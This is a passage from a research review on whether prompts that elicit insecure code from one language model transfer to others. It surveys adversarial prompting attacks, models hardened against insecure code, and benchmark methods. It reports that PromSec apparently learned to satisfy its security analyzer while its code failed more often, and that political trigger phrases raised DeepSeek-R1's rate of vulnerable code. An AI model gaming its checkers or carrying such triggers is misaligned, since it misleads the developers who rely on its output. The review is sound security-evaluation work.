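Their method did much worse in *NameTrap*, which tested it on four types of flaw with 200 queries and found a success rate of only 2.1%. The two figures come from different tasks and procedures, so a high success rate in one study may not carry over to another, even with the same model.

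An older attack, *DeceptPrompt* (Wu, Liu and Xiao, 2023), adds a harmless-sounding passage before or after an ordinary request. It needs the target model's output probabilities, which it uses to adjust the passage until a chosen vulnerable program becomes more likely. This worked on open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. A passage fitted to one model's probabilities might have less effect on another, so the attack's success rate should not be treated as a transfer rate.

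### Models hardened against insecure code

An ideal transfer test would take prompts that elicit flaws from an ordinary model and run them on a hardened version of it, which its developers have trained or otherwise steered to write safer code. The experiments above did not do this.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026) comes closest. The researchers tested three methods:

- SVEN is He and Vechev's method of steering a model with trained vectors, here toward secure code.
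- SafeCoder trains the model itself on examples of secure code.
- PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write code, repairs the flaws that an analyzer finds, and improves the prompt over several rounds.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts using fixed rules. One rule reversed the meaning of comments about security, so advice to check inputs became advice not to check them. Because the rewriting did not depend on any model's failures, there is no source model, and the experiment measures robustness to rewording rather than transfer.

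Reversed comments lowered the share of secure programs from 93.7% to about 81% for SVEN on a CodeGen model, and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder. PromSec's share, as measured by the analyzer Bandit, rose from 88% to 95%. The researchers suspect that PromSec had learned to satisfy the analyzer. Tests that ran the code support this suspicion, since 71% of PromSec's programs did not work with reversed comments, up from 60%.

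All three methods do poorly on the same tests even before the rewording. The table gives the share of programs that both worked and passed the security tests.

| Method | Original prompts | Reversed comments |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% |

(The paper also gives a stricter rate, for programs that pass these tests and satisfy every analyzer. It is higher than the rate for the tests alone in all three cases, which is impossible if the definitions are right.)

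SVEN can also steer a model toward insecure code. The reversed comments had the opposite effect there, raising the share of secure programs from 35% to 46%. The rewording apparently weakened SVEN's steering in both directions. A prompt that elicits flaws from a hardened model may therefore do so by weakening the hardening, and might have no such effect on the unhardened model. Anyone who searches for failing prompts on a hardened model should also run them on the unhardened one.

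In same-model tests, asking for secure code did little against deliberately altered prompts. In *Usability as a Weapon*, one added sentence lowered U-SPLOIT's success on Gemini from 82% to 76% for new features and from 56% to 44% for design constraints, but success for flexibility rose from 94% to 96%. In *NameTrap*, a similar sentence lowered the average rate over 30 combinations of agent and model from 22.3% to 19.2%, though the rate rose in 15 of them.

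### The leading models are missing

None of these transfer experiments included the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, though both appear in studies of insecure code on ordinary tasks. The most recent experiment, in *NameTrap*, used GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are smaller and cheaper than their developers' flagship models.

The existing results are a poor basis for guessing how flagship models would do. On other models' files, GPT-5.4-mini wrote command injection in only 3% of attempts but cross-site scripting in about half. Without results on the unaltered files, we can't tell how many of those failures the renaming caused.

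## Why models share some failures and not others

Most transfer results record only that two models wrote insecure code for the same prompt. One model may have introduced an SQL injection vulnerability and the other a hard-coded password, or both may have introduced an SQL injection vulnerability in quite different code. Comparing the code helps to find the cause, because a risky task can produce the same type of flaw in any model, while near-identical code suggests that the models learned it from the same source.

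### How much overlap to expect by chance

Models that fail often will fail on many of the same prompts by chance. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tested seven older AI tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on the same 81 Python prompts, and at least 73% of the generated programs were vulnerable. If two models each failed on 73% of prompts independently, they would both fail on about 53% of them.

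Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, ran 148 prompts from the same collection five times on each of five open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 3,700 programs and found a flaw in 68.8%. All five models wrote at least one insecure program on 94 prompts, none did on 3 prompts, and only some did on the other 51. Peng and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters more than the model.

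The reported figures imply that each model failed at least once on 80% to 90% of the prompts. If the models failed independently, all five would fail together on between 59 and 74 prompts. They actually did so on 94, at least 20 more, so some prompts do cause trouble for many models. The judge could account for part of the excess, since any tendency to flag code for certain tasks would affect its verdicts on all five models. It flagged twice as many programs as four static analyzers combined.

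### Three platforms with nearly the same flaws

Kahn and Hastings (2026) reported in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* that the choice of model made hardly any difference. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three Python scripts each: one to collect product data from a website, one to send emails from a template, and one to sort new files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and merged its findings into 17 types of flaw. Nine types appeared on all three platforms, five on two, and three on only one.

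The design makes the platforms look more alike than they may be. Kahn and Hastings told the reviewer to list no more than five flaws per script, and it listed exactly five every time, 45 in total. A script with twenty flaws would have received the same count as a script with five. The same tool decided which findings were duplicates, and nobody checked them by hand. Each platform also wrote each script only once, so the study can't show how often a flaw occurs. Copilot has mainly run on OpenAI's models, which means that two of the three platforms may not be independent. (The published counts also disagree slightly. The overlaps add up to 40 flaws and the platform totals to 39.)

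All three data collectors would fetch any address they received, including pages on a company's internal network. All three file sorters would move files outside the intended folders if the configuration file listed other locations. Both flaws follow closely from the requests. One request was for a script that takes a web address from the user, the other was for a script that reads folder names from a configuration file, and neither mentioned any limits.

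### Flaws that recur in one model's programs

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (February 2026) found differences between models. They had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,050 web applications, and scanned them with CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they then made a Feature-Security Table (FSTab) of the flaws that tend to accompany visible features such as a login page or a file upload. They listed a flaw only if it occurred with the feature at least three times.

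They used each table to predict the flaws in applications that the same model had written for new prompts. The predictions included at least one of CodeQL's findings in 69% of cases, compared with about 10% for random predictions of the same length. For Semgrep's findings, the rates were 73% and about 20%.

Kordonsky and colleagues also tested each model's applications with another model's table. The share of Semgrep's findings that the table predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36, which implies a fall from about 62% to 46%. They present this as evidence that each model has its own profile. But another model's table still predicted about three-quarters as many flaws as the model's own, so most of what the tables capture is common to several models.

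Some of the loss may be due to table length rather than different habits. The published tables range from 7 features for Gemini 3 Flash to 28 for Composer, a model from the company behind the Cursor code editor. A shorter table predicts fewer flaws, whichever model it describes. The paper singles out three models for large losses in the share of applications with a correct prediction: Grok (25.7 points), Composer (14.3) and Claude (13.8). These models also have the three longest tables, so any replacement was likely to be shorter.

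The study also found that, on average, 54% of the feature-and-flaw combinations in one kind of application, such as online shops, also appeared in other kinds, while only 36% appeared in a second application of the same kind. The first comparison covered four other kinds of application, so it had about four times as many programs in which to find a match. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than the researchers' inference that the flaws come from the model and not from the kind of application.

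The profiles are also less consistent than the researchers' word "fingerprint" suggests. Each model received each task in five wordings, and only 12% (Grok) to 36% (Composer) of the combinations appeared under more than one wording.

### Comparing the two studies

The FSTab tables can be used to check how far the two studies disagree. They list up to two recurring flaws for each feature, and those for password login are shown below.

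| Model | Recurring flaws in password login |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Lets users choose internal property names; predictable random numbers |
| GPT-5.2 | Cross-site scripting; redirects to unchecked addresses |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cross-site scripting; redirects to unchecked addresses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debug mode left on; no limit on requests |
| Composer | Lets users alter shared JavaScript objects; lets users choose internal property names |
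| Grok | Text patterns that can stall the server; sensitive data stored unencrypted |

Every model had recurring flaws in its login code, but only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same two. The rest of the tables follow a similar pattern. They contain 21 types of flaw, and 13 of these (62%) appear for more than one model, but only 33 of the 93 combinations of flaw and feature (35%) do.

The studies therefore mostly agree. Kahn and Hastings counted types of flaw, which models largely share. FSTab also records where each flaw occurs and whether it recurs, and models differ more on these measures. For example, when writing code to delete a database record, GPT-5.2 and Composer each made every one of their flaws in at least two programs, while the two Gemini models had no recurring flaws.

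The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. FSTab's published tables hide some overlap because they leave out rare flaws and any beyond the first two, but six models also have more chances to match than three. Neither study compared the code line by line, so two models with the same scanner finding may have written different code.

### Insecure habits from shared training code

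Developers train most code models on large amounts of public code, and much of it is probably the same across models. Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, name insecure open-source code as the main reason models write vulnerable programs, and Hajipour and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither group tested this. Training SafeCoder on examples of secure code showed that training data can change how often a model fails, but it did not show that public code causes different models to fail alike.

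A flaw in the FSTab tables is better evidence because it takes extra code to write. Flask's debug mode can let a visitor run code on the server. It is off by default, so a program is only vulnerable if someone adds a setting to turn it on. Five of the six models did this repeatedly, even alongside features that have nothing to do with debug mode, such as searching and registering an account. Tutorials often turn it on, and the models probably copied the habit from them. But each model may have learned separately that debug mode is convenient for a programmer trying out a new application.

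### Unsafe shortcuts and unstated requirements

Other shared flaws are, by contrast, safeguards that the models leave out. Five of the six FSTab tables include missing rate limits, which let an attacker send requests as fast as the server will answer. This flaw accounts for 15 of the 33 shared combinations of feature and flaw. A program without a rate limit is shorter and works equally well in a demonstration, so the only reason to add one is to guard against attacks. Models could make this mistake without having been trained on the same code.

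Tasks also differ in how many safeguards they need. In the study by Peng and colleagues, prompts about databases and logins led to more types of flaw than other prompts, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.43. Prompts about file uploads led to an average of 5.2 types, while prompts about integer overflow led to 0.9. Part of this difference is unavoidable because file-upload code can be insecure in more ways than integer arithmetic can.

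If models write insecure code because the prompt doesn't state the security requirement, stating it should help. Peng and colleagues conclude that words such as "secure" and "validate" have no effect, but none of their 51 riskiest prompts and only one of their 29 safest contained such a word, which is too few to tell.

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked each model to predict the security risks of a task, then gave it its own warnings when it wrote the code. The warnings reduced the intended type of flaw by 12.4% for GPT-4o but by only 1.9% on average across all models, and some smaller models did slightly worse than before. GPT-4o evidently knew about some flaws that it did not avoid unprompted, whereas the smaller models often gave themselves poor warnings or could not act on them. Two models can therefore fail on the same prompt for different reasons,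 and a reminder may help only one of the models.

Prompts that describe a safe program in detail seem to help several models. In PromSec, the method from the previous section, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes each improved prompt from a repaired program. Nazzal and Khreishah gave these prompts to Google's Bard and Meta's CodeLlama-13B, and the analyzers found very few remaining flaws in the resulting code.

This is a kind of transfer that makes code more secure, and it doesn't require the models to share a weakness, because a description of safe code is useful to any model that can follow it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison apparently starts from the flaws in the original programs, not from what Bard and CodeLlama wrote for the original prompts. Some of the programs may also not have worked, as happened in later tests of PromSec.

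### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. If the larger model tends to write insecure code, the smaller one may learn to do the same.

The best available example is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 50 programming tasks and added phrases to the system prompt, the general instructions that a chat model receives before the user's request. The phrases named a kind of organization or a political subject and were irrelevant to the task. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without them and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

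CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It reacted to the phrases much as R1 did, often more strongly. The two models have different origins and sizes, so R1's answers are the obvious link between them. But CrowdStrike gives no results for the Llama model before this training, so it may already have reacted to the phrases.

The 27.2% figure probably overstates the effect. CrowdStrike tried 120 combinations of phrases, apparently with 250 programs each, and this seems to be the largest increase it found. The highest of 120 results would be several points above average by chance alone. The company also reports significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong in general, which is stronger evidence than any single combination. An AI judge decided which programs were vulnerable and agreed with a human reviewer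 on 91% of a sample of 85.

### What ties a failure to one model

R1's reaction to political phrases is the clearest candidate for a failure limited to one model and its descendants. CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that training for political conformity gave these phrases negative associations that spread to programming. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. But CrowdStrike published the Western models' code security results only for prompts without the phrases, so the evidence that the phrases don't affect those models is incomplete.

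If the reaction to trigger phrases is specific to R1, a prompt containing one would elicit more flaws from R1 than from most other models. A researcher who didn't know about the trigger might attribute the extra flaws to the programming task. Rerunning the prompt without the phrase would reveal the mistake.

Most failures can be specific to one model without a hidden trigger. A model may do worse on prompts in its own style. This could explain ChatGPT's poor results on its own prompts, as could the selection effect. The system prompt can also make a difference, as it did with R1, and so can any other instructions that a researcher gives to one model but not another.

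To share a failure, a model must also attempt the task and get far enough to make the same mistake. Nazzal and Khreishah ran 50 prompts twice on four models, and CodeLlama-70B produced code in only 61 of 100 attempts. The other 39 contained no vulnerable programs because they contained no code, so they are not evidence of how secure its code would have been. The programs it did write had about as many flaws as those of the other models. Similarly, a weak model may never reach the step where a stronger one goes wrong. For example, its file upload code can't save a file in the wrong place if it never saves the file at all.

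The *NameTrap* results show that the coding agent matters too. Kordonsky and colleagues ran all six of their models in Cursor, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but the profiles could look different in another agent.

### Shared errors outside programming

Research on multiple-choice questions suggests that language models in general often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a second set of 349 open models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

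Common ancestry explains only a small part of why models share failures. In the second set, models from different companies and with different base architectures still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors. Sharing a company added 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added 8. More accurate models also agreed with each other more, even if they had little else in common. If this holds for code, the leading models may share more failures than the older and smaller models used in most transfer experiments.

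Models can choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question more often than random guessing would predict because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, which human test-takers who err would also tend to choose. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for certain options. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still shared some confident errors on 46 science questions, but one comparison had only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

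Many models can make the same error without every model making it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Unsafe shortcuts in code are similar in that many models take them, but a model with better knowledge can avoid them.

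### Is the transformer to blame?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each token can draw on information from other tokens. A prompt that works on several models may have exposed a flaw in this design, but models with the same training data or the same difficult task would also fail together, whatever their architecture.

In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) tested models that classify code, for example by author, by adding harmless code such as loops that never run. Additions developed on older code models fooled newer ones in up to 64% of cases. Li and Tang attribute this partly to common features of code and partly to "architectural compatibility", which they call the main factor in how similarly two models represent a program.

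Their measurements don't support that ranking well. Even the most similar pair of architectures scored only 0.051 on a scale where 1 means identical representations, and the others scored 0.002 or less. The scores also compare the models' internal numbers position by position, but the same position can have unrelated meanings in separately trained models. The models were also sensitive to different places in the code, with correlations below 0.1 for most pairs. Above all, every model was a transformer, so the results can't show how a non-transformer would have behaved.

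Kim and colleagues found extra agreement between models with the same base architecture, but such models often start from the same trained parameters and therefore share training data too. This is another reason the cause of the agreement is unclear.

If some transformers make a mistake and others don't, that is evidence that the architecture alone doesn't cause it. In the CWEval tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided cross-site scripting and the Qwen models did not, so a transformer can evidently learn to avoid that vulnerability. The architecture could still make some mistakes easier to learn than others, but no experiment described here tests this.

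### An experiment to separate the causes

If a researcher changes one cause at a time, each change should produce a different result. This is easiest to do with small models that the researcher trains from scratch.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Expected result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training code | Remove an insecure pattern from one model's training data | That model writes the pattern less often, and the others don't change |
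| Unsafe shortcut | Provide a library whose simplest function is safe | All models fail less |
| Unstated security | Add the missing requirement to the prompt | Models that know the safe method fail less |
| Another model's output | Train copies of one model on answers from different models | Each copy takes on the flaws of the model that taught it |
| Transformer architecture | Train a transformer and another type of network on the same data | The transformer fails more |

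A separate model should write the prompts, and every model being tested should receive all of them under the same conditions. For each program, the researcher should record whether it works, what type of flaw it has and what the insecure code looks like.

Comparing the type of flaw and the code a model writes can show whether the training examples and the task are both causing a failure. Suppose a researcher trains a model without any examples of a Flask page that inserts a visitor's name without escaping it. If the model still writes the flaw with the same code, it has probably found the shortcut on its own. If it makes the same type of mistake in different code, the training examples determined how it wrote the flaw, but the task was enough to cause one.

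Researchers can run some of these tests without training a model. They can add a security requirement or a safer library to the tasks they give existing models. They can also try CrowdStrike's phrases on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from before DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers. If the phrases have no effect on that version, the distilled model most likely learned its reaction from R1.

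## Using one model's failing prompts to test another

Prompts that made one model write insecure code are a good way to show that another model can write it too. Unless the researcher adds other prompts, they are a poor way to estimate how often the second model does so or to rank it against other models. If the second model writes secure code on all of them, that is almost no evidence that it is safe.

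### Showing that a model can fail

One vulnerable program shows that a model can write vulnerable code, regardless of which model the prompt came from or whether the target would have failed as often on control prompts. The researcher only has to confirm that the flaw is real, preferably by attacking the program, because an analyzer that wrongly flags 1% of safe programs would flag about ten in every thousand from a model that never fails.

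Prompts that made one model write insecure code can expose a weakness in another that a direct search missed, as ChatGPT's prompts did for code injection in CodeGen. Such prompts also work on newer models. The *PurpCode* researchers entered a model in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which five university teams attacked the entries. The researchers later ran 1,000 conversations aimed at the 8-billion-parameter version of their model on other models. According to the analyzer CodeGuru, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote secure code in only 54% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 57%.

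Those conversations were attacks, so they show only that the models can fail under attack. That is less worrying for most programmers than a failure on an ordinary request.

### Estimating how often it fails

The target model's failure rate on borrowed prompts applies to those prompts and to others that the same search would have found. It can overestimate how often the target fails in everyday work, because the search discarded prompts that the source model handled well. It can also be far lower than the failure rate on prompts found by searching on the target itself.

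In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much selecting tasks with some models raises the rate of flagged code on others. They had a DeepSeek model write Python tasks in risky areas such as database access and file handling. They kept a task if Ministral 3B, a small model, wrote working code for it and GPT-4o-mini wrote code that Bandit or Semgrep flagged. DeepSeek rewrote tasks that failed a check a limited number of times, and 298 starting points yielded 101 tasks.

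The researchers then gave the tasks to two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B. On the selected tasks, 10% of Qwen3-4B's programs and 5% of Seed-Coder-8B's passed Bandit, compared with 30% and 27% on 176 tasks that the selection had dropped. Using only the selected tasks would make the share of programs failing Bandit 12 to 14 points higher than using both groups.

This comparison mixes selection by difficulty with selection by safety, because the 176 tasks had dropped out for being too hard for Ministral. Only four tasks dropped out because GPT-4o-mini's code stayed clean through three rewrites. On those four, 75% to 100% of the other models' programs also passed Bandit. Transfer would produce this result, but Chenail-Larcher and colleagues rightly say that four tasks are too few to confirm it.

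The absolute rates also call for caution, because Bandit sometimes flags code that is not exploitable. To estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, a researcher needs a sample of real requests, such as the ChatGPT conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined.

### Ranking models

Which of two models appears safer can depend on which model's failing prompts they receive. On the C prompts that Hajipour and colleagues found using CodeGen, 49% of ChatGPT's programs were vulnerable, compared with 55% of CodeGen's. On the C prompts found using ChatGPT, the figures were 88% for ChatGPT and 52% for CodeGen. Chance could explain the 6-point gap but not the 36-point gap.

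Pooling the lists doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the share of prompts from each model. ChatGPT has the lower combined rate only if more than about 86% of the prompts come from CodeGen. Even with an equal split, ChatGPT's unusually high rate on its own prompts would make its combined rate higher, at 69% compared with 54% for CodeGen.

### The 280-prompt benchmark

Hajipour and colleagues built the CodeLMSec benchmark from prompts written by GPT-4 and Code Llama-34B, and avoided testing either model on its own prompts. For each type of flaw in each language, each model wrote 25 prompts, and the researchers selected 20 of the 50 after removing duplicates. A GPT-4 prompt qualified if at least one of GPT-4's five completions of it was vulnerable. The benchmark has 200 prompts for ten types of flaw in Python and 80 for four types in C.

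Five other models then each wrote five programs per prompt, and CodeQL checked the programs. In the table, "top-1" is the number of vulnerable programs among the models' highest-ranked outputs, and "top-5" is the number among all five. The last column includes only flaws of the types under study.

| Model | Python, top-1 (of 200) | Python, top-5 (of 1,000) | C, top-1 (of 80) | C, top-5 (of 400) | Python, top-5, types under study |
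|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 108 | 544 | 38 | 203 | 520 |
| ChatGPT | 118 | 567 | 44 | 256 | 486 |
| Code Llama-13B | 115 | 588 | 45 | 252 | 509 |
| StarCoder-7B | 122 | 622 | 59 | 283 | 492 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 152 | 747 | 51 | 260 | 424 |

CodeGen has the lowest count in all four published totals, and WizardCoder has the highest in Python. But 323 of WizardCoder's 747 vulnerable Python programs were flagged for flaws other than those under study, compared with 24 of CodeGen's 544. Without these programs, the Python order changes completely, with WizardCoder lowest and CodeGen highest. Some of the 323 may also contain a flaw under study, since the breakdown counts each program only once. Even so, the ranking clearly depends on which flaws the researcher counts.

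Many of the differences are also small. If programs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 8 percentage points in Python and 12 in C. In the Python totals, only WizardCoder clearly differs from the rest. The correlation was probably higher than 0.5 because the researchers used a low temperature of 0.2, and a higher correlation would widen the margins.

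### When weak models look safe

CodeGen's good result may partly reflect how little of its code works. Hajipour and colleagues warn about this, noting that CodeGen solved far fewer programming problems than ChatGPT in a separate test. Their benchmark has no functional tests, so a program that does nothing useful can count as free of flaws. But weaker models don't always produce fewer vulnerable programs. StarCoder-7B solved 28% of the same problems, compared with 51% for Code Llama-13B, yet it produced more vulnerable programs in both languages.

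Results on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications with functional tests and real attacks, show how large this effect can be. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested two models on it:

| Model | Working applications | Working and secure | Score if broken applications counted as secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.8% | 3.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 52.6% | 34.2% | 82% |

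The last column is calculated, not a published score. It makes Qwen look safer, even though Qwen produced a working, secure application only about a ninth as often. Patir and colleagues therefore do not report security alone.

Refusals can have the same effect. In *PurpCode*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote secure code for 39.6% of the CodeLMSec prompts, and a version trained with the SafeCoder method did so for 97.9%. But the trained version solved only 49% of ordinary programming problems, down from 80%, and answered 23% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On CWEval, where code must work and be secure, its score fell from 48% to 20%.

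### Newer models on the old prompts

*PurpCode* also tests several leading models of 2025 on the CodeLMSec prompts. The table shows the share of secure code for those prompts and for the conversations from the Amazon challenge.

| Model | CodeLMSec prompts | Conversations aimed at PurpCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 48.1% |
| o4-mini | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.1% | 57.3% |
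| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.8% | 44.2% |
| PurpCode-32B | 94.8% | 77.6% |

The prompts still led these models to write insecure code two years after publication. The rates look better than in 2023, when 59% of ChatGPT's highest-ranked Python programs were vulnerable, but the conditions were different. Every model in the newer test received a system prompt about safety and could write up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 in the original benchmark. The scores are also consistent with a total of 192 prompts, so the researchers probably used most of the Python prompts and none of the C ones.

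The ranking of the models again depends on the prompts. With PurpCode left out, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks fourth of five on CodeLMSec and first on the attack conversations, while Qwen3-32B falls from first to third. The detectors also differed (CodeQL for the first column, CodeGuru for the second), so the prompts may not be the only reason the ranking changes.

PurpCode's high CodeLMSec score is a limited guide to its security on other tasks. In the 14-billion-parameter version, PurpCode's training raised the CodeLMSec score from 39.6% to 98.4% but the CWEval score only from 48% to 52%. Those CWEval figures are consistent with a set of 25 Python tasks, in which case the improvement is a single task. Patir and colleagues tested all five of CWEval's languages and found that 30.3% of the trained model's programs were both working and secure, compared with 41.2% of the original model's. About 59%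 of each model's working programs were secure, so the drop came from the trained model writing fewer programs that worked.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found that PurpCode wrote working and secure code for 30.9% of CWEval's tasks, and that 64.1% of its working programs were secure. They were promoting their own training method, but Patir and colleagues, who were not promoting one, found much the same.

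The PurpCode researchers kept CodeLMSec's code out of the training data and checked for overlapping prompts, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is that the model was familiar with the form of the prompts, because about 21,000 of the training prompts also had a harmless opening that invites a vulnerable continuation. A model can learn to handle that form safely without becoming much better at other tasks.

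### Are relatives of the source penalized?

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing language test sets, with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and made them harder by removing questions that were easy for a chosen model, the adversary. They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few more could be removed. They did this with 18 adversaries and then tested 18 models on the remaining questions.

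Stronger adversaries left harder questions for nearly everyone. On one test, where most models had scored 80% to 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The order of the models changed from one adversary to another. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always fell several places, and it never rose. (The weakest models had no room to fall.)

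The CodeLMSec selection was much milder, since a prompt qualified with one failure in five attempts. But the large matching effect between CodeGen and ChatGPT suggests that mild selection can be enough, unless the effect arose because each model wrote its own prompts.

Two of the five models tested in the CodeLMSec benchmark are related to a model its prompts came from. Code Llama-13B is in the same family as Code Llama-34B, and ChatGPT is from the same company as GPT-4. ChatGPT ranks second in the Python totals and Code Llama-13B third, so neither has an obvious disadvantage, but they might have ranked higher with other prompts. The published counts don't separate the prompts by source, so a reader can't check whether Code Llama-13B does worse on Code Llama-34B's prompts than on GPT-4's, and by a larger margin than an unrelated model such as StarCoder.

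Of the models tested, PurpCode-32B did best on conversations aimed at its smaller version. This is only weak evidence against a penalty for related models, because the researchers do not say that they kept only conversations that had succeeded, and because they had trained PurpCode-32B to satisfy CodeGuru, which also judged the conversations.

Selection can also concentrate doubtful cases. Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Similarly, a code prompt can stay on the list because the analyzer raised a false alarm. RiskyPy has a related problem because it used Bandit and Semgrep both to select the tasks and to judge the results, so flaws that those tools can't detect, such as a missing permission check, never appeared.

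Model-derived tests still have value despite these problems, and Phang and colleagues consider the approach viable. Their filtered questions were also harder for models unrelated to the adversary, and some instability in the ranking is expected when many models score close to chance. Stronger models still did relatively better on question sets that people had written to fool a particular model. The case for such tests is stronger in code, because an attack that works on a program proves the flaw however the researcher found the prompt. Comparing models' totals can be unfair, though, because researchers may have searched for more of one model's weaknesses than another's.

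### Declaring a model safe

Suppose that a target writes 50 programs for borrowed prompts and none is vulnerable. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$$

which gives p = 5.8%, or about 6%. A clean result in 50 trials therefore can't rule out one vulnerable program in 20.

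That bound assumes 50 independent trials and a detector that finds every vulnerable program. If the 50 programs came from ten prompts, five from each, and programs from the same prompt always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent trials and the bound would be 26%. If the detector found only 34% of vulnerable programs, as CodeQL did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, the bound for 50 independent trials would be 17%.

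Different prompts aren't always independent either. LLMSecEval, a 2023 collection of 150 prompts, is the standard benchmark in this field according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). In *Toward Secure Code Generation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that its prompts describe only 51 different problems, because many are rewordings of one another. If a model writes one clean program for each prompt, the upper limit on its failure rate is nearly 6% based on 51 independent problems, rather than the 2% that 150 would give.

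More trials would tighten the bound, but only for prompts like the borrowed ones. ChatGPT never wrote code with a code injection flaw on CodeGen's Python prompts, but it did so 109 times on its own prompts. Only some of the prompts on either list were meant to cause code injection, but a tester who had only CodeGen's list could easily have concluded that ChatGPT doesn't produce this flaw.

Any claim that the target model is safe therefore requires, at minimum, a search on that model. Even a search that finds nothing is limited by its examples, detector and budget. A researcher can reasonably claim only that a particular search, with a stated number of attempts, found no flaws of the types it looked for.

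### Benchmarks that do not start from failures

A benchmark whose prompts don't come from one model's failures avoids the problem of testing models related to that model. The main alternatives to CodeLMSec also run the generated code, so they can distinguish secure programs from ones that don't work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Types of flaw | Origin of the tasks | How it judges code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
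| CodeLMSec | 280 | 13 | Prompts from GPT-4 and Code Llama-34B | CodeQL |
| CWEval | 119 | 31 | Short tasks with a security-relevant operation | Functional and security tests |
| BaxBench | 392 | 13 | 28 web applications, each in 14 programming environments | Functional tests and attacks |
| SeCodePLT | about 5,900 | 44 | Human-checked examples and variations on them | Tests, with static rules for some flaws |
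| CodeSecEval | 255 | 77 | Python tasks selected by researchers | Functional and security tests |

For *SECODEPLT* (2024), researchers wrote Python examples by hand, took C and C++ examples from real vulnerabilities, and adapted Java examples from an existing test suite. They then used GPT-4o to reword the tasks and separately changed names in the code. They ran the secure and insecure versions of each new example to check that the tests distinguished them. Each original can yield up to ten examples, so the 5,900 examples are far from independent. BaxBench's tasks are also far from independent because they are based on 28 basic applications.

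CodeSecEval (Wang, Cao and colleagues) describes CodeLMSec as a stress test for malicious prompts. It is fair to call CodeLMSec a stress test, but its prompts are not malicious, because they look like ordinary openings and do not ask for insecure code.

Fixed tasks can be too easy for some models and too hard for others. Patir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as a coding agent, and 91.6% of its CWEval programs were both working and secure, which leaves little room to measure improvement. On BaxBench the figure was 41.8%, but Qwen2.5-14B produced so few working applications there that its security was hard to measure. The best argument for using models to select prompts, as RiskyPy does, is that the researcher can adjust the difficulty by choosing different source models.

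CWEval and BaxBench are better starting points for ranking models, because their tasks were not chosen based on any model's failures. Prompts found by a search are better for exposing further flaws in models that already do well on fixed tasks.

### A workable procedure

The following steps combine the two approaches. They cost more than running a published list, but most of the work is automatic.

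1. Have a model that will not be tested write one large pool of prompts, with functional and security tests for each task.
2. Set aside a random sample of the pool as control prompts.
3. Run at least three source models from different families on the rest, and keep a separate list of each one's failures.
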